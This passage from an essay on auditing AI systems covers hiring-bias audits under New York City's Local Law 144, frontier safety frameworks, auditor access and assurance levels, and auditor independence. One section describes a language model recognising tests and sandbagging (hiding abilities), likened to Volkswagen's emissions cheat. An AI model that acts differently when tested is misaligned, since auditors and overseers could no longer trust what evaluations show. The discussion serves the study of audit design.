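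A performance standard has the opposite weakness, because a tool might reach 0.80 one year in a company where nobody would notice if the ratio fell the next. Some faults also can't be seen in the finished product. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tampering with training data, which can be imperceptible in the finished model, so an auditor has to examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. The paper compares this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the end product alone.

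Lam and colleagues combine the two kinds of standard in the 14 criteria they wrote for New York City's hiring law. Eight are about calculating unequal impact, three are about governance and three are about risk assessment. The governance criteria require the company to make someone accountable for the risk of unequal impact, define that person's duties and show that he or she has carried them out. A sub-criterion requires the person to have real influence over changes to the product.

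The parts are supposed to inform each other. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of search results, the auditor who checks the calculation should consider whether "selected" ought to mean "appeared on the first page". The law explicitly requires only the calculation. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they thought the calculation was unreliable without its context. Their company sells these audits, so it has an interest in what they include, but the example about search results is still valid.

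### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence so far of what happens when a legislature writes only part of an auditable standard. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

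The law sets a definite measure, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the earlier example, the rates are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women, so women have an impact ratio of 0.67. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them.

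The city sets no threshold for the ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 complies by publishing that figure, and would also comply by publishing 0.30. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but the city did not adopt it. Publishing a summary with a bad result therefore satisfies the city, but it could help a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer make a case against the employer. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

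The law also leaves uncertain which tools need an audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. If a researcher finds no audit on an employer's website, the employer may be breaking the law or may have no duty to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

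The researchers tested the law in the autumn of 2023 with 155 students at Cornell University, who searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that an employer sends only after someone applies. Still, the students had training and a list of what to look for, so ordinary applicants would probably find less.

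Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told another research team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York. They consider their data consistent with selective publication but cannot prove that it occurred.

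*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, from 44 reports, collected by November 2024. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and an audit needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53 per cent.

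Their study is most useful as a test of reliability, and the audits did poorly even on the part of the law that looks most definite. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had read the rule differently, mostly disagreeing about which groups could serve as the comparison, which the city could have settled with one sentence in its rules. Suppose that an employer's largest racial group has a selection rate of 30 per cent and that the tool chose three of the five applicants from a very small group, a rate of 60 per cent. The large group's ratio is 1 if the auditor leaves the small group out of the comparison and 0.5 if the auditor includes it.

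In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If 50 more people had applied to the imaginary employer without stating their sex, and all of them were women, the tool would have chosen between 40 and 90 of 250 women. Women's selection rate would be between 16 and 36 per cent. With the men's rate held at 30 per cent, the ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

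The rules also let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records. Some auditors used scores from a random number generator, which don't measure how the tool treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had also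 found only one problem when it examined the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

Unclear criteria could produce a gap of that size, but so could careless checking. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which suggests that its checking was careless. Researchers had found these 32 companies through their published audits, so the comparison also leaves out the larger question of how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

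Timko and Schmidt report the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law. The department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence because the law makes non-compliance so hard to observe.

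The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces. More investigators could find employers who wrongly claim that the law doesn't cover them, but they can't treat a ratio of 0.67 as a failure, because the law sets no threshold. Adding a threshold might not have been enough, because if a low ratio meant a ban, employers would have even more reason to decide that their tools fell outside the law.

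### Who writes the criteria for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers have written many of their own criteria, in documents usually called safety frameworks. A framework lists capabilities that could cause severe harm and commits the developer to precautions if its models acquire those capabilities. Manheim and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

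An auditor can use such a document. If a developer promised to run a test before release and did not run it, two auditors would agree that it broke its promise. Other promises are harder to audit. A framework might require stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful help" to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer could test this by asking one group of novices to plan the work with the model and another to plan it with only an internet search, then having experts score both sets of plans. But an auditor could reach a finding only if the framework defined a novice, described the task and stated how large a difference in scores counts as meaningful.

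Even a precise framework would have difficulty meeting the neutrality test, because the developer chooses the threshold, may already know roughly how its models score, and can revise the document later. Companies do not write the accounting principles that their auditors apply to them. Developers had reasonable grounds for writing their own frameworks, since they know their models best and someone had to start before outside bodies had anything to offer. But a clean audit against a developer's own framework shows only that the developer kept its word, not that keeping it was enough to protect anybody. Requiring developers to fix each threshold before testing and publish the reasons for every change would help, because an auditor could then at least see when a threshold had moved and why.

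Public standards fill only part of the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems but, as Faveri and colleagues note, does not specify what an assessment must contain. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply technical standards for those systems. These standards concern high-risk uses such as hiring, so an auditor could not use them to determine how much help with hacking a general-purpose model may give. Independent bodies have written their own criteria, but in 2024 Lam and colleagues reported that the industry had not widely adopted any of them.

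Manheim and colleagues think that writing more fixed standards is harmful, because inconsistent standards multiply and then go out of date. Within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images. In early 2023, AutoGPT began using several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps, a use OpenAI had not anticipated when it evaluated GPT-3.5. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for example if its users get better biological design tools.

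They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would write and keep revising the methods and standards for audits. They point to the bodies that set accounting standards or oversee medicines and nuclear energy as examples, and they want people harmed by AI systems to have a voice alongside developers and regulators.

The claim that fixed standards do harm is too strong. The confusion over comparison groups in New York had nothing to do with the speed of AI progress, and a clearer definition written in 2023 would still be useful today. But the confusion is also a good argument for a board, which could have answered the question once for every auditor instead of leaving each to guess.

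Companies could come to dominate a board because they have much of the expertise, and Manheim and colleagues themselves warn of such capture in the regulation of medicines. Frequent revision would make results hard to compare, since a model could pass in March and fail in October without having changed. The board could number the versions of its standards and have auditors apply the old and new ones side by side for a while. The standards would bind nobody until a law, a contract or a large customer required them.

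### Gaming the measure

When people use a measure to make decisions, it tends to become less reliable. Wright and colleagues cite well-known statements of this by Donald Campbell (1979) and Charles Goodhart (1984), and note that the problem is worst for results close to a decision rule. For example, exam scores become less trustworthy when schools use them for admissions, and scientists find ways to get a result past the threshold for statistical significance.

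The imaginary employer could raise its ratio from 0.67 to 0.80 in several ways. It could choose 48 women instead of 40. It could choose 50 men instead of 60, which would lower the men's rate to 25 per cent without helping any women. It could also stop counting 34 of the rejected women as applicants, on the grounds that they lacked a basic qualification, which would raise the women's rate to 24 per cent without changing anyone's treatment. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related worry, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or the model that gives the best figures. Lam and colleagues concede that their own criteria could also be reverse-engineered by companies, but do not expect this to be an immediate problem.

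Even when everyone is honest, a measure can also cause harm by narrowing attention to what it counts. Local Law 144 has auditors examine race and sex, so an employer could get a clean audit for a tool that rejects disabled applicants. Lam and colleagues warn that very restrictive legal requirements turn an audit into a checklist, while very broad ones are too easy to meet.

Vague criteria are easier to game than definite ones, which is the best reply to the charge of gaming. An employer that only has to be "fair" does not need to manipulate any figures. New York's experience also suggests that leaving out a threshold does not remove the temptation to game the audit. Employers already had a threshold in mind from federal practice, and it was simpler to avoid a bad result by deciding that the law did not apply, or by keeping the report off the website, than by altering the data.

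Better drafting can block some of the tricks. A rule that everyone in the tool's log counts as an applicant would stop the employer from removing the 34 women. Publishing the selection rates as well as the ratio would expose the cut in the number of men. Keeping the test questions secret would not help here, because the employer can calculate the ratio from its own records. A standards board could also replace a measure once companies learned to exploit it.

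Narrowed attention is harder to fix, because nobody can set a pass mark for a harm that nobody knows how to measure. A partial fix is to let auditors report serious concerns outside the criteria, separately from the verdict. This brings back some of the individual judgement that definite criteria are supposed to remove, but it would let the auditor of the hiring tool report that no applicant over 60 got an interview, even if the standard only compared men and women.

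## Evidence: what can be verified and what the auditor may see

The strictest wording of the hiring standard settled almost everything except whether the tool's log was genuine, which no wording can settle. An auditor usually arrives after the events and has to work from the traces they left, such as logs, emails, test results and staff memories. A claim is verifiable if an outsider can examine those traces and they would look different if the claim were false. A signed statement that "our staff take safety seriously" fails this test because a careless company could sign it too.

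Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability because people often confuse the two in AI. Even when nobody can explain why a model gave a particular answer, an auditor can establish what the user asked, what the model answered and which version was running, as long as the developer logged this information.

### From the activity to the finding

Suppose a developer promises that a trained reviewer will read, within 24 hours, every conversation its software flags as a possible request for help with a weapon. The software flags 50,000 conversations in a year and opens a ticket for each, which a reviewer closes after deciding what to do. If an auditor picks 60 tickets at random and finds that reviewers closed all 60 in time, that finding may be accurate but still mislead a reader.

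The records an auditor relies on may be misleading or missing. A reviewer who has fallen behind can close a ticket without reading the conversation, and the log will look the same as if they had read it. If a fault stops the software from opening tickets, the auditor will have none to sample.

The auditor chose tickets at random, but from a list the developer supplied. Random selection does not help if the list leaves out the three weeks when the reviewing team was short of staff. The usual remedy is to compare the list with a source the team does not control. If the flagging software counted 50,000 conversations and the list has 47,000 tickets, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 3,000.

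The sample may also be too small. Suppose reviewers missed the deadline on 1 per cent of tickets, or 500 in the year. A random sample of 60 tickets would have about a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of including no late ones. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to examine 299 tickets.

Finally, the finding is only about time, and readers probably care more about whether the reviewers stopped dangerous requests. To check this, the auditor could ask a second expert to judge the same conversations and compare the decisions, but only if the developer kept the conversations. Protecting users' privacy is a good reason to delete conversations after 30 days, but the auditor then can't verify the reviewers' judgement.

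### Checking the controls instead of the work

Rereading all 50,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours, about a year's work for five people. The auditor would therefore examine the ticket system and the supervisors who oversee it. Michael Power calls this arrangement the control of control.

Power argued that organisations build such systems partly to have something to show, and staff then arrange their work to produce the evidence. Verma and colleagues add that, in Power's account, making things auditable includes negotiating what counts as acceptable knowledge. Work that can be recorded on a form counts, but a reviewer's hunch that a polite customer is dangerous is much harder to record.

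An audit can become a ritual even when the auditor is independent, if the auditor sees only records that a procedure was followed. For example, a developer might require its head of safety to sign a checklist before each release. An auditor with no ties to the company finds signatures on all 12 of the year's checklists and truthfully reports this. But the auditor has no way to know whether the head of safety read the test results before signing.

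In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) asks why auditing keeps growing when so many people have criticised it. He looks for the answer in the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a result back to its source. He argues that producing the trail shapes people so that they are disposed to keep producing it. For example, a researcher might at first fill in a form after each safety test and later design tests to fit the form. Power accepts that auditing does not always damage the work and may improve it.

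Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledges three criticisms of his original thesis: it concentrated on Britain, it lacked a mechanism, and it "sampled on the dependent variable". The last means that he studied places where auditing had already taken hold, so his evidence cannot show how often it fails to. The thesis is therefore a good reason to look for ritual in an AI audit, but it does not establish how likely an auditor is to find it.

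The argument for checking controls is that nothing else is practical at this scale, and some checks do test the work itself. But a check is only a ritual if a broken control would pass it as easily as a working one. The auditor of the weapons reviewers could plant 30 fake conversations that plainly call for action. If reviewers close one ticket in five unread, the chance that they would read all 30 is about one in 800. The test would take a few hours. Confirming that the company has a written reviewing policy would be even quicker, but the company would pass whether or not anyone followed the policy.

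AI developers currently tend to keep too few records. Verma and colleagues describe a fast-moving industry where developers work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional. The resulting gaps in the logs and in the history of the training data make auditing harder. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which should help, but it also gives companies their first strong reason to write documents mainly for auditors.

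### What makes AI systems hard to verify

An AI model may change during an audit, unlike a company's accounts for a past year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each finding cover only a stated version of the model, with its components, permitted uses and operating environment. A new version would need a new review, and so would the same version in a new setting, because a model that drafts emails safely might screen job applicants badly.

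If this rule applied to every small update, auditors would always be behind, so a workable version has to say which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for when an error is material, but Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreed equivalent for changes to an AI model. They do offer a way to check that customers are using the model the auditor tested. The auditor can build a statistical signature of the tested model from its outputs and compare it with the public model's signature.

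Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. An auditor therefore has to repeat a test and estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer. If it does so in one of every 1,000 attempts, an auditor who makes 100 attempts will see no harmful answers about 90 per cent of the time. A million such requests from the public would produce about 1,000 harmful answers, and an attacker can keep asking until they get one.

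A test may give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice exam in virology can show what a model knows about viruses, but little about whether it could guide a novice through a failed experiment. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an audit of AI systems that classify melanoma. The auditors claimed to assess the systems but measured only the models, with figures such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that a model detects. In a clinic, a system's performance would also depend on the quality of the photograph and on whether the dermatologist believes the warning.

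The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A language model might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without being programmed to, and might then hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. More test questions would not help if the model recognised those too. The auditor would have to make the tests more realistic, compare the results with logs of ordinary use, or look inside the model for signs that it was hiding an ability. The auditor could do only the first of these without the developer's help.

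### A review of audits that examine whole systems

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to failures of integration. Boeing had updated the flight-control software without adequate review, and pilots had no training to counter its errors. The aerospace industry has used special audits since the 1960s to examine how parts work together, so Davis and colleagues looked for an equivalent in AI.

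In November 2024, researchers searched six databases and added papers from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents to screen. They kept 58, all about audits that looked beyond the model. Such an audit might check whether a hospital's software garbles patient records on the way to a diagnostic model, how physicians use the model's advice, or what happens when one AI system's summary becomes another's input.

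The review, published in August 2026, compares these audits with three conditions from aerospace. The auditor should be independent and external, the process should follow a standard or certification framework, and tests should be done at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. Most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor, and nearly 75 per cent were internal. Fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard. The audits met the testing condition, but only because Davis and colleagues had excluded documents that didn't look at the wider system.

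These results are poor, but they reflect research more than the audits that companies buy. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Over half did not specify who the auditor was, so some may have had an outsider in mind. Davis and colleagues also accepted any work that described itself as auditing, and they searched mostly academic sources, which would miss confidential audits. Fewer than a third of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and the search ended before the latest arrangements at frontier developers began.

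Their explanation for the lack of outsiders is still persuasive. Developers took part in 47 per cent of the audits, often because nobody else could access the data and the model. It is therefore often hard for an AI audit to combine knowledge of the system with independence from it.

Access is harder still when several companies supply parts of a system. An audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca ran into difficulty because outside partners had supplied training data and models. Michigan's Auditor General requested data about an algorithmic system at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the agency relied on its supplier, FAST Enterprises, for such data and failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share information with whoever verifies a customer's system.

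### What each kind of access can support

In 2024, most outside auditors of advanced models could only send queries and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that this "black-box" access was not enough. The paper also described "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. It recommended that auditors disclose which kind of access they had, because readers cannot interpret a result without knowing this. Later proposals have kept much of this scheme and added the company's decisions and staff to what auditors should examine.

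Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. An auditor who can only query the model can disprove this by getting such help once. Failing to get it shows only that these testers did not succeed with these methods in the time they had. A separate filter may also be blocking answers that the model is able to give. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to learn what would happen if the safeguards failed. They also want auditors to see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, which could show that it came close to answering when it refused.

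White-box access lets the auditor work with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can train the model a little further and see whether it gives competent instructions where it used to refuse. If it does, a thief who stole the weights might be able to do the same, although the extra training may have taught the model something new. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, but researchers still understand this activity poorly, so finding none is weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. The auditor can't learn about other models the developer may be running from one model's weights.

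Training records and interviews can show whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, whether an earlier internal test went badly, and whether a manager overruled the safety team. An interview may also reveal that staff skip a step the written policy requires. But employees may mislead an auditor out of loyalty or fear, or may be wrong, and documents may leave out important facts. Neither records nor interviews can establish what the model is able to do, so an auditor who has only read the files should not offer an opinion on the biological weapons claim.

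The three kinds of access therefore cannot replace one another. Even with full white-box access to the weights, an auditor who could not talk to the staff would know less about a rushed release than one who had talked to the people who ran the tests.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues propose turns such differences into AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates.

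| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
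| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or has broken well-studied cryptography |

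A level describes the grounds for a conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. An auditor could report at a high assurance level that a company's safeguards are very poor. At AAL-1, a typical favourable conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that a sample of the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that the company had followed its release procedure.

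AAL-2 improves on AAL-1 because it can expose carelessness and a habit of reporting only favourable tests, but neither of these lower levels offers much protection against fraud like Parmalat's. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They admit that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields.

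The technical obstacle to AAL-3 is that an auditor has to rule out large training runs that the company has not disclosed. This requires compute accounting, which means tracking the use of computing power and checking it against what the company declared. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips available for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the declared work accounts for 8.4 million, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 600,000. Some chips may have been idle or under repair, but 600,000 chip-days would also be enough to run 10,000 chips on a secret project for 60 days. To tell the difference, the auditor needs logs that the company cannot alter and some proof that a particular model came from the declared training. Brundage and colleagues describe such accounting as technically challenging.

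AAL-3 also requires institutions that a developer cannot simply buy. Several accredited auditors would have to stay for years, someone other than the developer would have to pay them, and an oversight body would have to read the full reports and check the auditors' work. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification. Auditors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, several teams would work independently, and governments would probably have to take part. AAL-4 is intended for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

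In January 2026 they suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they said both dates were uncertain. The dates look optimistic, because each level needs new technology, new institutions and developers' cooperation at the same time.

Several of the scale's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits. The scale also combines access, time, breadth and independence in a single number. An expert team that had the model's weights for two weeks but never met the staff would not fit any level, so a report should describe the access as well as give the level.

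### Access and trade secrets

Apart from the risks of theft and misuse, developers have legal and commercial reasons to limit what outsiders see. Privacy law protects some of the data, export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain files, and an auditor who works for two rivals could carry ideas from one to the other. But a developer could call almost anything a secret. Davis and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries get access even though those industries have intellectual property too. Under an international programme for auditing medical devices, for example, regulators have full access to the systems under audit.

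Company mergers offer one solution. Two competitors that plan to merge should not see each other's prices before the deal is complete, so they send the figures to a "clean room", an isolated digital environment. A separate "clean team" studies the figures there and stays out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, in which auditors would work on the developer's premises or on secured and monitored devices. An audit firm could also divide the work so no single person sees everything.

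If an auditor works in a room that the developer controls, the developer can watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an environment that hides the tests from the developer and protects the model from the auditor. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can do both in principle. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

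Confidentiality terms are simpler. The auditor signs a contract and faces damages or professional penalties for a leak. But the same contract may let the developer block unfavorable findings. Kalkar and colleagues insist that these protections must not allow a company to withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings. A sensible contract would forbid the auditor to reveal how the developer filters its training data, but would let the auditor report that the filter had failed.

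Contracts work badly when the parties disagree about what is necessary, because the party that holds the evidence can simply wait. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for this, in a paper of November 2026 on independent verification organizations (IVOs). That is the name in recent US laws and bills for licensed or designated private bodies that check AI systems or their developers. The procedure has four steps:

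1. Before testing, the IVO records a plan that states the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed, as well as where and for how long the IVO will have access.
2. The body that designates and oversees IVOs decides whether the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk. It also checks that the IVO can keep the material secure.
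3. A company that objects to a request has to propose an alternative.
4. If they still disagree, an impartial arbitration authority decides whether the company must comply or whether the alternative is good enough. Its decision is final and legally binding.

Suppose an IVO asks for 40,000 conversations from a developer's biological weapons tests. The developer objects that they contain dangerous details and offers a summary written by its own staff. The arbitrator could reject the summary because the developer would still control the evidence. It could then accept a later offer to let two vetted auditors read a random sample on the developer's premises, which would give the IVO what it needed without the conversations leaving the building.

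The EU's Digital Services Act already does part of this. It lets researchers request data held by large online platforms if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate. A platform can ask for the request to be changed if it proposes another way to meet the need. The law also mentions "data vaults" for sensitive material. These rules are a useful model, but an auditor who suspects concealment must be able to follow unexpected leads, which a researcher with a fixed question may not need to do.

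Kalkar and colleagues allow for such leads. The IVO can ask for more as it learns more, provided it records the reason, and its report must separate planned tests from later exploration. These rules protect readers from an auditor who runs 50 tests and presents the one alarming result as if that test had been the plan. They also make it harder for a company to narrow the question once the results look bad.

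However, a plan filed in advance could help a developer prepare for the tests. The IVO could avoid this by showing the developer the list of evidence it wants and sharing the exact test questions only with the oversight body. That body would need staff who understand the methods, or it would approve whatever looked reasonable. The arbitrator would also need short deadlines, because if a developer releases a model every few months, a six-week dispute could use up much of the period in which the finding would be useful.

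If the company still refuses, Kalkar and colleagues would let the IVO report "insufficient evidence". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company has no adequate justification for its refusal. An adverse inference gives companies a stronger incentive to cooperate, but it is fair only if someone other than the auditor judges the justification, which is another reason to have an arbitrator.

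None of this binds a developer that is free to end the audit. California's law of September 2026 lets the state designate IVOs but does not require any developer to use one. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators "employee-like" privileges, which could give them far more access than most outsiders have had. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also narrow it, and a binding ruling on access has force only if a law or contract prevents the company from ending the audit when it loses.

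## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

A developer that can end an audit can influence the auditor's conclusions as well as the evidence. An auditor that finds a serious fault may be less willing to report it if the developer can hire someone else next year. This pressure mainly lowers *r*, the chance that an auditor reports a breach it has found.

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact if no tie or pressure changes what they examine, conclude or report. They are independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no good reason to suspect such a tie or pressure. An auditor who owns shares in a client does not appear independent but may still report every fault, while one with no financial ties may go easy on a founder she admires. Readers cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so the rules mostly deal with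 appearance. Appearance also matters because readers who doubt the auditor will discount true reports along with false ones.

Imagine a small firm that tests models for an AI developer. Several things could make it reluctant to report a fault:

- The developer may provide so much of the firm's income that losing the contract would mean laying off staff.
- The firm may also sell the developer advice on its safeguards. It then has a second contract to protect, and next year it will be testing its own advice.
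- After several years, the testers may know the developer's staff well and stop questioning their explanations.
- The developer may threaten to sue, or demand a conclusion before a launch date.
- The testers may hope for more work, for jobs at the developer or for early access to its next model.

The hope of access can influence even an assessor that charges nothing. A non-profit that studies frontier models needs access from developers to do its research, and it could lose that access if it writes a critical report.

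### Why a flat fee is not enough

An auditor who is paid only for a clean report has a reason to write one. A flat fee removes that reason, but the auditee still decides who gets the next contract.

Suppose the developer pays the testing firm the same fee whatever the result, and the firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from the contract, which it expects to keep for another five years. If reporting a fault would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the report would cost the firm an expected 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000. If concealing the fault had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm $2 million in fines and lost clients, the expected cost of concealment would be $100,000. The firm would therefore do better financially by staying silent.

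DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms feel this temptation less, because a firm with many clients has more business to lose if a concealment is discovered. In the example, discovery would have to cost the firm more than $4 million for honest reporting to be more profitable than concealment.

An auditee can also look for a favourable opinion before it hires an auditor, which is known as opinion shopping. This can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model's safeguards are borderline, and each of four competent firms, judging independently, has a 30 per cent chance of finding them adequate. A developer that sounds out all four has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one will approve. Definite criteria make this harder, and without them auditors will eventually notice that lenient firms get more work.

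An auditee can also pay for an audit and then keep the result private, as auditors in New York said some of their clients had done. Disclosure helps a little. For example, public companies in the United States must announce a change of auditor and describe any recent disagreement with the old one, which warns investors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

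Since 1996, the more polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. The low payments suggested that some auditors never took the measurements.

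The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened but not where.
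4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether factories would accept a levy.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that particle emissions from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit at 7 per cent of these plants, but the back-checks found 59 per cent. Auditors had also reported 73 per cent of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Inventing a result just under the limit was convenient because it showed compliance without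 looking too good to be true.

Across all the pollutants, the results were approximately as follows:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop.

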